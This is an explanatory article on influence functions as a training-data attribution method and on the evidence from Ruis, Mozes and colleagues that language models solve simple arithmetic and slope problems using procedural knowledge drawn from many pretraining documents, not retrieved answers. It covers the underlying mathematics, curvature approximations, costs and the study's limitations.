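# Influence-function evidence on whether language models reason from procedures or from memorized answers

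## What an influence function measures and why it bears on reasoning

Influence functions are a statistical method of training-data attribution. They estimate how much a single piece of training data contributed to what a trained model does. Researchers have begun to use influence functions to look for the sources of particular answers in the training text of large language models, which is more than anyone could read. One question they hope to settle is whether a model solves a mathematical problem by applying a method or by putting together answers it stored during training.

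In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) gave the sum (7 − 4) × 7 to a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere's Command R series and told it to think step by step. The model wrote that 7 − 4 = 3, then that 3 × 7 = 21, and answered 21. It may have met both equations in its training text, perhaps in unrelated places, and reproduced one after the other. This is answer retrieval, in which the model produces a result, or the result of each intermediate step, because it stored that result from training text. Or the model may have learned how to deal with brackets, subtraction and multiplication from many other sums, worked examples, formulas and programs, and applied what it learned to these numbers. Information on how to reach a solution is called procedural knowledge.

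We can't tell from a model's written steps whether it worked out each answer or retrieved it from memory, because the steps would look the same either way. In a plain-language account of their study, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues call retrieval a poor strategy for a task as structured as arithmetic, since the model would have to remember an answer for every step it might need. But they don't rule it out for small sums.

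### Why unseen problems no longer settle the matter

Machine-learning researchers used to check for memorization by testing a model on problems held back from training, which it could not solve by remembering them.

The check works only if the researchers know that the held-back problems are absent from the training data. Developers now train language models on trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and Ruis and colleagues argue that nobody can reasonably keep test questions out of that much text. Several groups have found large shares of common benchmarks in training sets. Searching for copies and deleting them is only a partial remedy. Ruis and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which detectors that look for shared runs of words missed reworded benchmark questions, which could still affect the models' test performance.

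Simple arithmetic makes the difficulty worse. Even if the exact string "(7 − 4) × 7" appears nowhere in the training text, its two steps, 7 − 4 = 3 and 3 × 7 = 21, almost certainly do, and a model could answer by recalling them. Testing it on much larger numbers would make recall of a whole answer less likely, but success on those problems wouldn't show how the model gets to 21.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, was the first study to apply the method to models of this size. It points out that a model could arrive at any single output in many ways, from plain memorization to creative problem solving. One response is to reverse-engineer the model's internal computation, but at the time researchers had mostly managed this in small and simplified networks. Influence functions approach the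 problem through the training data instead. If the model retrieves memorized answers, documents that contain those answers should matter most for its output. If it applies a method, documents that demonstrate the method should matter, whatever numbers they use.

### The quantities involved

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. For a stretch of text, it is the sum, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each one. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps against the gradient.

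Fine-tuning is a shorter second stage of training on selected examples, such as instructions with good responses. Both large studies of influence in language models look for sources only in the pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues used fine-tuned versions of the Command R models to generate the answers, because these follow instructions much better than the base versions, and then computed the documents' gradients on the base versions.

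A query is a prompt together with the model's completion. A document is a stretch of pretraining text that researchers score against the query, and in both studies it is 512 tokens long. The researchers want to explain the completion's log-probability, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole completion given the prompt. Probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their logarithms add. The negative of the log-probability is the completion's information content, measured in nats. A completion with a probability of about two in a billion has an information content of 20 nats.

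An influence score of 1 is an estimate that one more copy of the document in the training set would raise the log-probability of the completion by 1 nat, which multiplies its probability by e, about 2.7. That would be a large effect for one document, and Grosse and colleagues found scores above 0.1 to be rare. Long completions contain more nats of information than short ones, so their log-probability can change more. Ruis and colleagues therefore divide each score by the information content of the completion. For example, a score of 1 on a 20-nat completion becomes 0.05 per nat.

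### The counterfactual and the formula

An influence function scores a document by estimating, from the trained model alone, how much the log-probability of a completion would change if the document were added to the pretraining data and the model were retrained from scratch. Measuring this change by actually retraining the model is called counterfactual retraining, and it is infeasible for a model with billions of parameters and millions of candidate documents.

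The trick is to treat the presence of the document as a dial instead of a switch. Suppose there are N documents in the training set, and write θ for the parameters. Training has found the θ that makes the average loss as small as possible. Call that average loss J(θ), and add to it the loss of the extra document z, L(z, θ), with a weight ε in front:

$$\theta^\star(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \big[\, J(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta) \,\big]$$

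At ε = 0 the parameters are those of the current model, and at ε = 1/N the document counts as much as any other. Retraining would give the parameters at ε = 1/N. The influence function instead measures how fast the parameters change as ε moves away from zero. Using it to estimate the parameters at 1/N means assuming that this rate stays constant.

Calculus gives the rate. At a minimum all the forces on the parameters cancel. When the new document begins to push, the parameters shift until the other documents push back equally hard, and how hard they push back per unit of movement depends on the curvature of the average loss. The matrix of these curvatures, with one row and one column for every parameter, is the Hessian, H. Setting push against push-back gives the influence on the parameters, and one further multiplication gives the influence on any smooth quantity f that depends on them,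 here the log-probability of the completion:

$$\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^\star) \qquad\qquad I_f(z) = -\,\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^\star)$$

The estimated change in f from one full extra copy is this number times 1/N.

The second expression is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor, ∇L, is the gradient of the document's own loss, which determines how the document would push each parameter. A document that the model already predicts almost perfectly has hardly any gradient, and so hardly any influence. The inverse Hessian converts the push into a movement. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) describes it as the "resistance" of the other training points: the more sharply changing a parameter would raise the loss on the rest of the data, the less a given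 push moves it. The first factor, ∇f, is how much the completion's log-probability responds to each parameter. Multiplying the movement by this response and summing over all parameters gives a large number only if the document moves the parameters on which the completion depends. The minus sign is there because training moves parameters against the gradient of the loss.

The middle factor, which contains the Hessian, can change which training examples count as helpful, so dropping it and simply comparing the two gradients can mislead. Koh and Liang tested this on a small classifier that told handwritten 1s from handwritten 7s. When they left out the Hessian, every training image of a 7 was scored as helpful for recognizing a given test 7. Including it showed that many of the 7s were harmful, because they looked so unlike the test image that training on them lowered the classifier's confidence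 that it was a 7.

The sign of an influence score differs between studies, depending on whether f is a loss or a log-probability. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) shares its convention with most later work on language models. A positive score means the model would be less confident in its output without the document, and a negative score means it would be more confident.

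### An example with one parameter

An example small enough to check by hand shows how the formula works and where it goes wrong. Suppose the model is a single number θ, the loss on a data point x is (θ − x)²/2, and the data are 1, 2 and 3. The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 2. The curvature is 1 everywhere, so the Hessian and its inverse are both 1.

We now add a fourth point, x = 5, at weight 1/3, the same as each of the others. The gradient of its loss is θ − 5, which is −3 at θ = 2. The influence on θ is therefore −1 × (−3) = 3, and at weight 1/3 the predicted shift is 1, which moves θ from 2 to 3. The actual new θ is the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 5, which is 2.75.

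For the query, let f = −(θ − 4)²/2, which measures how close θ is to 4. It stands in for the log-probability, since it is never above zero and increases as θ approaches 4. At θ = 2 its slope is 2, so the influence on f is 2 × 3 = 6. With a weight of 1/3, the predicted gain in f is 2.

| | Before | First-order prediction | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 2 | 3.0 | 2.75 |
| f | −2 | 0 | −0.78 |
| Gain in f | | 2 | 1.22 |

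The prediction is too high by nearly two thirds, for two reasons. First, the formula holds the new point's gradient at its initial value of −3, although the gradient weakens to −2.25 by the time θ reaches 2.75. The formula therefore overshoots, putting θ at 3.0. Second, f flattens near its peak, but the formula extends the initial slope of 2 in a straight line. Moving θ from 2 to 3.0 would raise f by only 1.5, but the formula predicts a rise of 2, to f = 0, the value for a perfect fit, even though θ would still be one unit away from 4. The flattening of f accounts for 0.5 of the total error of 0.78, and the overshoot in θ accounts for the remaining 0.28.

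This error arises because the estimate is first-order, meaning it uses only the slope at the starting point. The error falls quickly as the weight shrinks. With a thousand copies each of 1, 2 and 3, a single added 5 has a weight of 1/3000, and the predicted gain is 0.0020000, compared with an exact gain of 0.0019988. One document in a pretraining corpus weighs far less than that. However, a neural network's loss is not a simple parabola, so a small weight does not by itself guarantee a good estimate.

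In the toy case, if we add another point at 2 instead of at 5, the formula gives an influence of exactly zero, because θ is already 2. Yet the original point at 2 was a third of the data that determined θ. An influence score estimates how much one more copy of a document would change the model, which is narrower than how much the document contributed to the model overall. The two could differ greatly for a fact like 3 × 7 = 21, which may appear many thousands of times in the training data.

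### Making the Hessian manageable

The Hessian has a row and a column for each parameter, so for a model with 7 billion parameters it has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. No computer could store it, let alone invert it. Koh and Liang instead approximated the product of the inverse Hessian and a query's gradient through repeated small corrections. Each correction only requires multiplying a vector by the Hessian, which can be done without forming the matrix. But each correction takes at least as much computation as a gradient, accurate results often require thousands of corrections, and the whole procedure must be repeated for each query.

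Grosse and colleagues replaced this with a compact approximation of the matrix that they fit once per model and reuse for every query. The approximation, called eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), relies on a series of simplifications.

They first replace the Hessian with a close relative, the Gauss-Newton Hessian G. Developers stop training a large model before its loss reaches a true minimum, and away from a minimum the Hessian can have negative curvature in some directions, where the argument about push and push-back fails. G never has negative curvature. With G, the scores estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) instead of the effect of full retraining. The PBRF is a more local counterfactual that stays near the trained parameters. For a language model, each entry of G corresponds to a pair of parameters and is the average product of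 their gradients, with next tokens sampled from the model's own predictions.

The next simplification treats the layers of the network as independent. It sets to zero every entry of the matrix that links parameters in different layers, which leaves one square block per layer. Martens and Grosse (2015) introduced it in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* to speed up training, not for attribution. Grosse and colleagues simplify further by counting only the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately, and holding fixed the attention layers, which carry information from one token to another. The perceptron layers contain most of the parameters, and earlier work had located factual knowledge there. Leaving out the attention layers could matter more for a study of reasoning. Ruis and colleagues also leave them out, and they point to research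 that places certain forms of reasoning in those layers.

A single block is still enormous. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries. Here the structure of a layer helps. The gradient for the weight between one input and one output is a product of two numbers, the strength of the input signal and the gradient arriving at the output. An entry of the block is thus the average of a product of four numbers, two input signals and two output gradients. Martens and Grosse assumed that the signals are statistically independent of the gradients, and then the average splits into an average over pairs of signals times an average over pairs of gradients. Two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 hold all of these averages:

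$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S$$

A contains the averages for the inputs, S contains those for the outputs, and ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. This approximation needs only two million numbers instead of a trillion. Its inverse takes little computation, because the inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the two inverses.

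The independence assumption is crude. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (George, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) corrects part of the resulting error with little extra computation. Any curvature matrix has a set of axes, its eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue for each axis gives the curvature along it. In the factored version, every eigenvalue must be an eigenvalue of A times an eigenvalue of S. If A has the eigenvalues 1 and 2 and S has 1 and 3, the four axes of the product must have curvatures 1, 2, 3 and 6, even if the true curvature along the last one is 4. George and colleagues keep the axes but replace these products with curvatures measured directly, as the average squared gradient along each axis. For the layer with a million weights, this adds a million numbers, which is manageable.

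They also proved that the total squared error across all entries is never larger for the corrected matrix than for the uncorrected one. They cautioned that a closer matrix does not guarantee a more accurate influence score, because the score uses the matrix's inverse multiplied by a gradient.

The correction also helps account for relations between tokens in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer processes every token of a document with the same weights, so the document's gradient is a sum over hundreds of tokens that may be related to one another. Grosse and colleagues estimate A and S as though the tokens were unrelated, but use the exact summed gradients to measure the curvature along the axes. This still misses relations between tokens that do not line up with those axes.

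The last step is damping. The measured curvature is close to zero along many axes, and dividing by it would let an accidental direction dominate the score. Damping therefore adds a small constant λ to every eigenvalue before the inversion. Grosse and colleagues set λ for each layer to a tenth of that layer's average eigenvalue. Damping pulls estimates towards zero. In the one-parameter example, it would change the curvature from 1 to 1.1 and the predicted gain from 2 to about 1.8. That is closer to the true gain, but only because the undamped estimate was too high.

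Even with these simplifications, the approximation contains more numbers than the model has parameters. Ruis and colleagues used 100,000 documents sampled evenly across pretraining to estimate about 70 billion curvature numbers for the 7-billion-parameter model and about 320 billion for the 35-billion-parameter model.

### The cost of scoring a corpus

Researchers save a good deal of computation by multiplying each query's gradient by the inverse curvature once and reusing the result for every document. To score a document, they multiply this adjusted query gradient by the document's own gradient, entry by entry, and sum the products.

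That leaves the documents' gradients, which no formula can avoid computing. Computing a gradient requires running the document forward through the model and then running the error backward, as pretraining does with every document it uses. Scoring an entire pretraining corpus therefore costs about as much as pretraining did, which Grosse and colleagues put in the millions of dollars for the models of 2023. A naive approach would incur that cost again for each new query.

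One remedy they tried was to preselect candidates with TF-IDF, a standard search technique that ranks documents by the distinctive words they share with the query. Keeping only the top 10,000 greatly reduced the computation, but it also biased the result in a way that would be especially damaging for a question about reasoning. A page that explains how to multiply out a bracket using different numbers may share so few tokens with (7 − 4) × 7 that the filter would discard it before anyone could measure its influence.

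The better remedy is query batching. A document's gradient does not depend on the query, so it can be computed once and used for many queries, provided that all the adjusted query gradients fit in memory together. Each is as large as the part of the model under study, so Grosse and colleagues compress them to make them fit. A query's gradient for one layer is a matrix. Before the curvature adjustment, its rank (the number of independent patterns needed to rebuild it) cannot exceed the number of tokens in the query, which is usually small. The rank can be higher after the adjustment, but in practice 32 patterns reproduced the scores with negligible error. For a 1,000 by 1,000 layer, this means storing 64,000 numbers instead of a million, and hundreds of queries then fit in memory.

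Ruis and colleagues used a faster, approximate form of the same compression. They also split the curvature matrices into smaller pieces, two for the 7-billion-parameter model and four for the 35-billion-parameter one. To test how much these shortcuts changed the scores, they computed scores for a 124-million-parameter model with and without them. The correlation with the full calculation was 0.96 with compression alone and 0.93 with compression and four pieces. This test compares one approximation with a fuller one, so it cannot show how either would compare with retraining.

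Batching lets queries share a pass through the documents, but that pass still takes computation, so both groups searched samples. Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million sequences for most of their experiments. Ruis and colleagues drew 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by taking six random examples from every pretraining batch. With 100 queries for each of two models, they computed a billion scores. Neither group scored documents outside its sample, including any that may have mattered a great deal.

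### From robust statistics to language models

The idea grew out of a concern about bad data. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied what is essentially the derivative of an estimator, a rule such as the mean that turns a set of data into a number. The derivative measures how much a small change in the data moves the result. The example with 1, 2, 3 and 5 is one case. A new point's influence on the mean grows in proportion to its distance from the mean, without limit, so a single extreme value can move the mean by any amount. Hampel compared the mean with more robust estimators, such as the trimmed mean, which discards the extreme values.

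Statisticians then applied the tool to regression, varying the weight of one case at a time to find out which cases a fitted line depended on. Cook (1986), one of the pioneers of such diagnostics, wrote that Hampel's construction might be "more of a hindrance than a help" for this purpose.

Koh and Liang took the formula from that literature and applied it to image classifiers, including neural networks that violate its assumptions. Others applied it to language tasks, but model size remained the obstacle. According to Grosse and colleagues, the largest models previously studied this way were image models with 300 million parameters. Roger Grosse had co-invented the factored curvature approximation eight years earlier, and his group used it to compute influence functions for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Their queries included simple facts, role-play, mathematics and programming.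 Ruis and colleagues, including Juhan Bae from the Anthropic study, focused on reasoning. For each Command R model, they compared 40 mathematical queries with 40 factual ones, which a model can answer only from memory, to see how retrieval affects the scores.

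## The case that models draw on procedures

Laura Ruis, first author of the Command R study, began the project thinking that language models might do arithmetic by retrieving answers. She expected the training documents that influenced a model's answer to a simple sum to contain the answers to its steps. She and her colleagues concluded the opposite. They published the paper in November 2024, revised it in March 2025 and presented it the next month at the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

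The argument compares influence scores for factual and mathematical questions. A model can't work out the height of Mount Everest by any method, so the scores for factual questions like that one should show the pattern that retrieval produces. If the scores for mathematical questions look similar, the model is probably retrieving those answers too, and if they look very different, it is probably doing something else.

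### The questions

Besides the 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions, each model answered 20 control queries, which resemble one type or the other but have the answer in the prompt. In one of them, the prompt gives the slope of a line as −22, and the question is what the slope is.

The reasoning questions came from three tasks, with 20 questions for each:

| Task | Model | Example | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
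| Two-step arithmetic | 7B | (5 − 3) × 12 | Numbers from 0 to 20, positive answers |
| Slope of a line through two points | 7B and 35B | (94, 62) and (95, 19) | Numbers from 0 to 100, answers can be negative |
| Linear equation | 35B | 5x + 21 = 91 | Numbers from 0 to 100, positive answers, unknown always called x |

The slope of a line is how far it rises for each unit it moves to the right. To calculate it from two points, one divides the change in y by the change in x. None of the questions has a fraction as its answer.

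Ruis and colleagues set these limits because they wanted tasks that the models could do. They required at least 80% accuracy on a larger set of 100 questions, with step-by-step reasoning and no worked examples in the prompt. The 35-billion-parameter model reached that level on linear equations only when the solution was positive and the unknown was x rather than another letter such as y or z. The choice of letter would make little difference to a person who knew how to solve equations, so whatever the model had learned about them was narrow.

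Each model's factual set contains 20 questions that the model answered correctly and 20 that it got wrong. The two sets share 16 questions. The larger model's questions are more obscure. One, for example, asks for the year the Beinecke Library opened.

For each query, the researchers ranked the 5 million sampled documents from most helpful (raising the log-probability of the completion the most) to most harmful (lowering it the most). Before reading any documents, they divided each score by the size of the document's gradient and ranked them again, because documents with very large gradients can otherwise reach the top of the ranking for unrelated queries.

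### Where the answers ranked

When asked for the world's tallest mountain and its height, the 7-billion-parameter model answered Mount Everest, at 8,849 meters (29,029 feet). The most influential document for this completion is a list of trivia questions with answers. The fifth question is about the highest mountain in the world, and its answer lists Everest's height as 8,848 meters (29,029 feet). The documents ranked 4th, 6th and 7th by influence also contain the answer.

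Other factual questions gave similar results. The 35-billion-parameter model correctly answered that a housefly larva is called a maggot, and a pest-control company's page with that information ranked 6th. For a question about who painted 32 canvases of Campbell's soup cans, five of the top 500 documents contained the answer, the highest at rank 3. Some documents with answers were in other languages, such as a Portuguese news report about a 19-year-old climber that gave Everest's height and a French one about a Belgian political crisis that mentioned Brussels as the capital.

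To count such cases, Ruis and colleagues searched the top 500 documents for each query (the top 0.01% of the sample). They listed keywords for each query and read every document in the top 100 that contained any of them, even if the only match was a single digit. Then they had Command R+, a larger Cohere model with about 100 billion parameters, look for the answer in all 500 documents, and checked its hits by hand. Command R+ found every answer they had found themselves, and some more.

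"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" used a broad definition of an answer to a reasoning question. A step counted even if it appeared in words, in a different order or as part of a longer calculation. The steps could also come from separate documents, so for (7 − 4) × 7 it was enough if one document contained 7 − 4 = 3 and another contained 3 × 7 = 21. This definition made evidence of retrieval easier to find, but the study still found very little.

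| | 7B factual | 7B reasoning | 35B factual | 35B reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly answered queries with the answer in the top 500 | 55% (11 of 20) | 7.4% (2 of 27) | 30% (6 of 20) | 0% |
| All queries with the answer in the top 500 | 30% (12 of 40) | 5% (2 of 40) | 17.5% (7 of 40) | 0% (0 of 40) |
| Times an answer appeared, counting repeats | 30 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

The first row shows the percentages that Ruis and colleagues published, which leave out the questions that the model got wrong. They don't give the number 27, but two cases make up 7.4% only if the 7-billion-parameter model answered 27 of its 40 reasoning questions correctly. Including the wrong answers lowers the percentages, but the contrast remains, with the smaller model's factual queries still six times as likely as its reasoning queries to have an answer near the top. The difference between the two models on factual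 questions means little, because answers to the larger model's questions were harder to find.

The two reasoning queries with an answer in the top 500 are weak examples of retrieval. For one of them, (5 − 3) × 12, the document ranked 2nd is a worksheet on the order of operations, in which 5 − 3 becomes 2 within a longer expression. A reader would need to understand the notation to extract 5 − 3 = 2 from it. The same worksheet is in the top 10 for 11 of the 20 arithmetic queries, so it seems to rank high mainly for some reason other than containing this answer. The page about maggots, by contrast, is not in the top 10 for any other query. The second step of the calculation, 2 × 12 = 24, is in the document ranked 68th. For the other query, the documents containing the two steps are ranked 67th and 83rd.

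Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out a limitation in these figures in *Under the Influence*, a test of influence functions on small language models. Even for facts, a document with the answer reached the top 500 in only 30 to 55% of cases. A model must have stored a fact to answer correctly, so the search missed the source of that fact about half the time or more. Failing to find the answer to a particular sum is therefore poor evidence that the model didn't retrieve it. The evidence is the difference between the two groups of questions. That difference would be weaker evidence if the sample had contained no answers to the sums, but Ruis and colleagues found answers to many single steps further down the rankings.

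### What ranked high for a slope

The slope questions show most clearly what ranked high instead of the answers. In one, the 35-billion-parameter model had to find the slope of the line through (94, 62) and (95, 19). It first stated that the slope is the change in y divided by the change in x. It then substituted the numbers to get (19 − 62) / (95 − 94), simplified this to −43 / 1 and correctly answered −43. To do this by retrieving answers, it would have needed to store 19 − 62 = −43, 95 − 94 = 1 and the result of the division.

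Ruis and colleagues show two of the documents that ranked high for slope questions. One is a short JavaScript program that takes the coordinates of two points, x1, y1, x2 and y2. It first checks whether x1 equals x2, in which case the line is vertical and has no slope. Otherwise it computes the slope as (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1), uses it to find the y-intercept, and returns the equation of the line. The other document is a textbook-style multiple-choice question about the slope of a line through the points P(x₁, y₁) and Q(x₂, y₂). One of the four choices is a version of the formula that wrongly adds the coordinates. The solution gives the version that subtracts them.

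Both documents give the rule for calculating a slope, but neither contains the coordinates of an actual point, so the model could not have taken the answer to any slope question from them.

Documents with this rule, in code or in mathematics, reached the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope queries with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. This is unlikely to be chance, because the top 100 were drawn from 5 million documents. Ruis and colleagues identified 20 different documents with the rule, 7 in code and 13 in equations. Eight of them account for all 51 appearances in the larger model's rankings, so each appeared for about six of the 20 queries on average. Pages that each supplied the answer to only one question would not recur across queries like this.

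The researchers couldn't read every top document for every query, so they also had Command R+ label how each reasoning query related to its top 500 documents. The results differed somewhat across the three tasks. For two-step arithmetic, there were 10,000 query-document pairs, and a pair could have several labels. Command R+ applied the label for similar operations on other numbers, such as much larger or smaller ones, 4,691 times. It applied the label for code containing arithmetic 4,038 times and the label for similar operations on similar numbers 2,246 times. This fits well with the use of procedural knowledge, because a sum with much larger numbers can demonstrate a method but can't supply the answer.

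The label for similar operations on similar numbers was much more common for the smaller model's slope questions, appearing 7,312 times. This makes retrieval harder to rule out here, though "similar" covers a wide range and the direct search found no answers to slope questions.

The evidence for procedures is weakest for linear equations. The most common label was for documents that contain linear equations without solving them. Command R+ applied it 13,434 times, sometimes more than once to the same pair, but applied the label for mathematics that solves a linear equation only 2,415 times. The label for similar algebraic operations on similar numbers was also among the most common. A page of unsolved exercises could teach a model what equations look like, but not how to solve them.

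All these counts depend on how a language model labeled documents, and its labels were not always reliable. Ruis and colleagues had to discard the label for step-by-step reasoning because Command R+ gave it to almost every document.

The slope documents are good evidence that the model learned the formula from pages that teach it, but weaker evidence about how it calculates that 19 − 62 is −43. An influence score covers the whole completion, including the sentence that contains the formula. A page with the formula could therefore rank high because it makes that sentence more likely, without affecting the subtraction that follows.

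### Documents that matter for many questions

Ruis and colleagues read only a tiny part of the sample of documents. To use all of it, they compared the rankings with one another. If a model has learned a method for finding slopes, a document that helps or hinders it on one slope question should do the same on others. If the model instead retrieves each answer from separate documents, there is no reason to expect this pattern.

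For every pair of queries, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two queries' influence scores across all 5 million documents. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no such relation. Pairs of slope queries had an average correlation of 0.32 with the smaller model and a higher one with the larger model. Pairs of factual queries averaged only 0.06 with the smaller model and 0.03 with the larger one.

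An average correlation of 0.32 is clearly above zero but not strong. At that level, the scores for one slope query account for about a tenth of the variation in the scores for another. Correlations vary widely between pairs of queries, and some reach 0.96. The question about (94, 62) and (95, 19) has a correlation of 0.89 with one about (90, 20) and (94, 64). The answers are −43 and 11, and the two lines have nothing in particular in common. But the larger model used the same steps and wording in both cases, so the completions differ only in their numbers.

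Because the completions share wording, a document might help with both simply by making that wording more likely. Ruis and colleagues accept that formatting explains part of the correlation, but they argue that it can't explain all of it, based on control queries that resemble the reasoning questions but involve no calculation. For linear equations, however, the average correlation is only 0.16, and they conclude that superficial similarities can account for most of it. The correlations therefore support a shared method only for arithmetic and slopes.

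Ruis and colleagues found no consistent correlation between different tasks. Documents that helped the larger model with slopes did not tend to help it with linear equations, and the researchers say they have no evidence of transfer from one kind of reasoning to another.

The lack of any correlation between the two tasks is surprising because they require some of the same operations. Solving 5x + 21 = 91 involves subtracting 21 from 91 and dividing the result by 5, and finding a slope also involves subtracting and then dividing. If the scores reflected a general ability to subtract, learned from many documents, some of those documents should matter for both tasks. The result suggests that the scores mostly reflect something more specific, such as how to set out a slope problem. It's also possible that the scores leave out the parts of the model that carry out the subtraction. Ruis and colleagues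 raise this possibility, observing that the actual numbers seem to contribute little to the correlations and suggesting that the attention layers, which they did not include, may determine those numbers.

### How much a single document matters

If a model retrieves answers, it should also depend heavily on the few documents that contain them. To test this, Ruis and colleagues added up the documents' influence on each query, per nat of the completion, first for the top few percent of helpful documents and then for larger and larger portions of the ranking.

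Total influence was higher for most factual queries than for the reasoning queries, in every portion examined. It also varied much more among factual queries than among reasoning queries. Both differences were larger for the 35-billion-parameter model.

The variation is informative because the 5 million documents are a random sample. Suppose the sample contains one in every thousand documents. If 500 documents in the full corpus mention the year the Beinecke Library opened, the sample will miss all of them about 60% of the time. Otherwise it will contain one or a few, which could have high scores. If 500,000 documents demonstrate subtraction, the sample will contain about 500 of them, and another sample would contain almost the same number. Totals for factual queries should therefore be high or low depending on whether the sample includes the right documents, while totals for queries that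 depend on a common method should be steady. Ruis and colleagues found this pattern and conclude that the models draw on a broader set of documents when they reason.

For the larger model, however, the top-ranked documents accounted for a slightly larger share of total influence on reasoning queries than on factual ones. One would expect the reverse if reasoning draws on more documents. Ruis and colleagues suggest this may be because a model must see a fact many times before it remembers it, but they also allow that the result may be noise.

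### Where the influential documents come from

The researchers know what share of Cohere's pretraining data comes from each source, so they could check whether some sources appear among the influential documents more often than they would in a random sample.

For reasoning queries, the strongest result is for StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites where many of the questions are technical. Its share of the top 50 documents was about 50 times its share of the pretraining data for the smaller model and 62 times for the larger one. A source that combines mathematics and trivia was also far overrepresented, at 24 and 21 times its normal share. But it was about as overrepresented for factual queries, at 27 and 16 times, so it does little to distinguish reasoning from retrieval. Wikipedia was 5 to 6 times as common as expected for factual queries.

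Between roughly the 5,000th and 50,000th places in the rankings, code datasets had about twice their normal share for reasoning queries and about half their normal share for factual queries. This supports the case for procedures because a program is close to pure procedural knowledge. It sets out the steps of a calculation and leaves the numbers to be filled in.

However, nearly the same sources dominate the other end of the rankings, where documents make the completion less likely. This shows that code and StackExchange strongly affect how these models answer mathematical questions, but not that the effect is usually good. A harmful document in this sense need not contain mistakes. It may only make another way of writing out the solution more likely, which leaves less probability for the one the model wrote. Ruis and colleagues don't know what distinguishes helpful code from harmful code,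 and they leave the question to future research.

Evidence from a later stage of training gives some independent support for the value of code. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning? (2025)* reports an influence-function study of Meta's openly available LLaMA3-8B after fine-tuning on a mixture of mathematical and programming examples. The examples that helped most with mathematics were mainly mathematical, but code also contributed noticeably. Mathematical examples also helped with programming.

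### From the patterns to the conclusion

Ruis and colleagues combine these results into an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A model that retrieves its answers should depend strongly on the documents that contain them, and different questions should depend on different documents.
2. The scores for factual questions mostly have this pattern, so influence functions can detect retrieval.
3. The scores for reasoning questions do not have it, even though some of the answers are in the sample.
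4. The documents that do rank high for reasoning questions often demonstrate the method, and many of them matter for other questions that need the same method.
5. The models are therefore probably not retrieving the answers, but applying a general strategy that combines procedural knowledge from many documents.

The move from facts to sums assumes that a memorized arithmetic result would affect influence scores in the same way as a memorized fact, which may be wrong. A score measures only the effect of one more copy, so documents with an equation as common as 3 × 7 = 21 could have almost no influence even if the model recalls the product every time. The Everest example is some evidence against this worry, because a document with the answer ranked first even though Ruis remarks that the question is apparently very common in the pretraining data. But small products are probably even more common.

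Ruis and colleagues describe their results as evidence rather than proof. They consider an alternative explanation, that the models rely on documents so rare that the sample missed them, but think this unlikely for something as ordinary as subtracting and multiplying small numbers.

Ruis and her colleagues also draw a narrower conclusion than their paper's title might suggest. They claim that models can, in principle, produce reasoning steps without retrieving the answers, so the retrieval hypothesis is not always true, but they leave open that it sometimes is. Ruis expects a model to memorize the answers to particular questions if they occur often enough in its training data. The group therefore still considers contamination with test questions a real problem, and Ruis suspects that it improves scores on the affected tests while making reasoning less robust in general.

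Ruis and her co-authors don't deny that the models' reasoning is brittle, and one of their examples shows how odd it can be. Asked for the slope of the line through (93, 28) and (74, 47), the smaller model correctly divided 19 by −19. It then multiplied by −1 "to reverse the direction of the line", which isn't part of the method. Done properly, this step would have turned the right answer of −1 into 1, but the model made a second mistake that canceled the first, and gave −1. Ruis accepts that models without tools clearly don't reason formally, in the sense of running a program on variables, and that their reasoning still depends on the statistics of the pretraining data.

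Ruis and her colleagues suggest that developers may not need training data that covers every case of a problem, and could concentrate on documents that demonstrate a wide range of procedures. The lack of transfer between tasks limits how much work this would save. A developer would not need a document for every pair of points, but might still need separate documents for slopes, for linear equations and for every other kind of problem. Ruis hopes that some kind of data, perhaps code, will prove useful for many kinds of reasoning.

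### Attempts to repeat the result

No other group appears to have repeated this comparison of factual and mathematical questions on an open model with a public training corpus. Outsiders can't repeat it on the original models because Cohere has not released the pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues published their queries, the completions, the correlations and some of the highest- and lowest-ranked documents, so readers can judge whether those documents contain methods or answers. They also compared their private code with a public implementation on a small model, and the scores correlated at 0.99. That makes a programming error unlikely, but it doesn't test whether the findings hold for other models.

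Several groups have since done related work on models whose training data they could search. Ai2, a research institute that releases its Olmo models with their training data, describes one such project in *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026). Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty used influence functions to find out where a model's social reasoning comes from, meaning its ability to interpret people's beliefs, emotions and intentions. They compared tests of social and scientific reasoning with tests of knowledge in the same two areas, and sorted the influential documents by topic and format.

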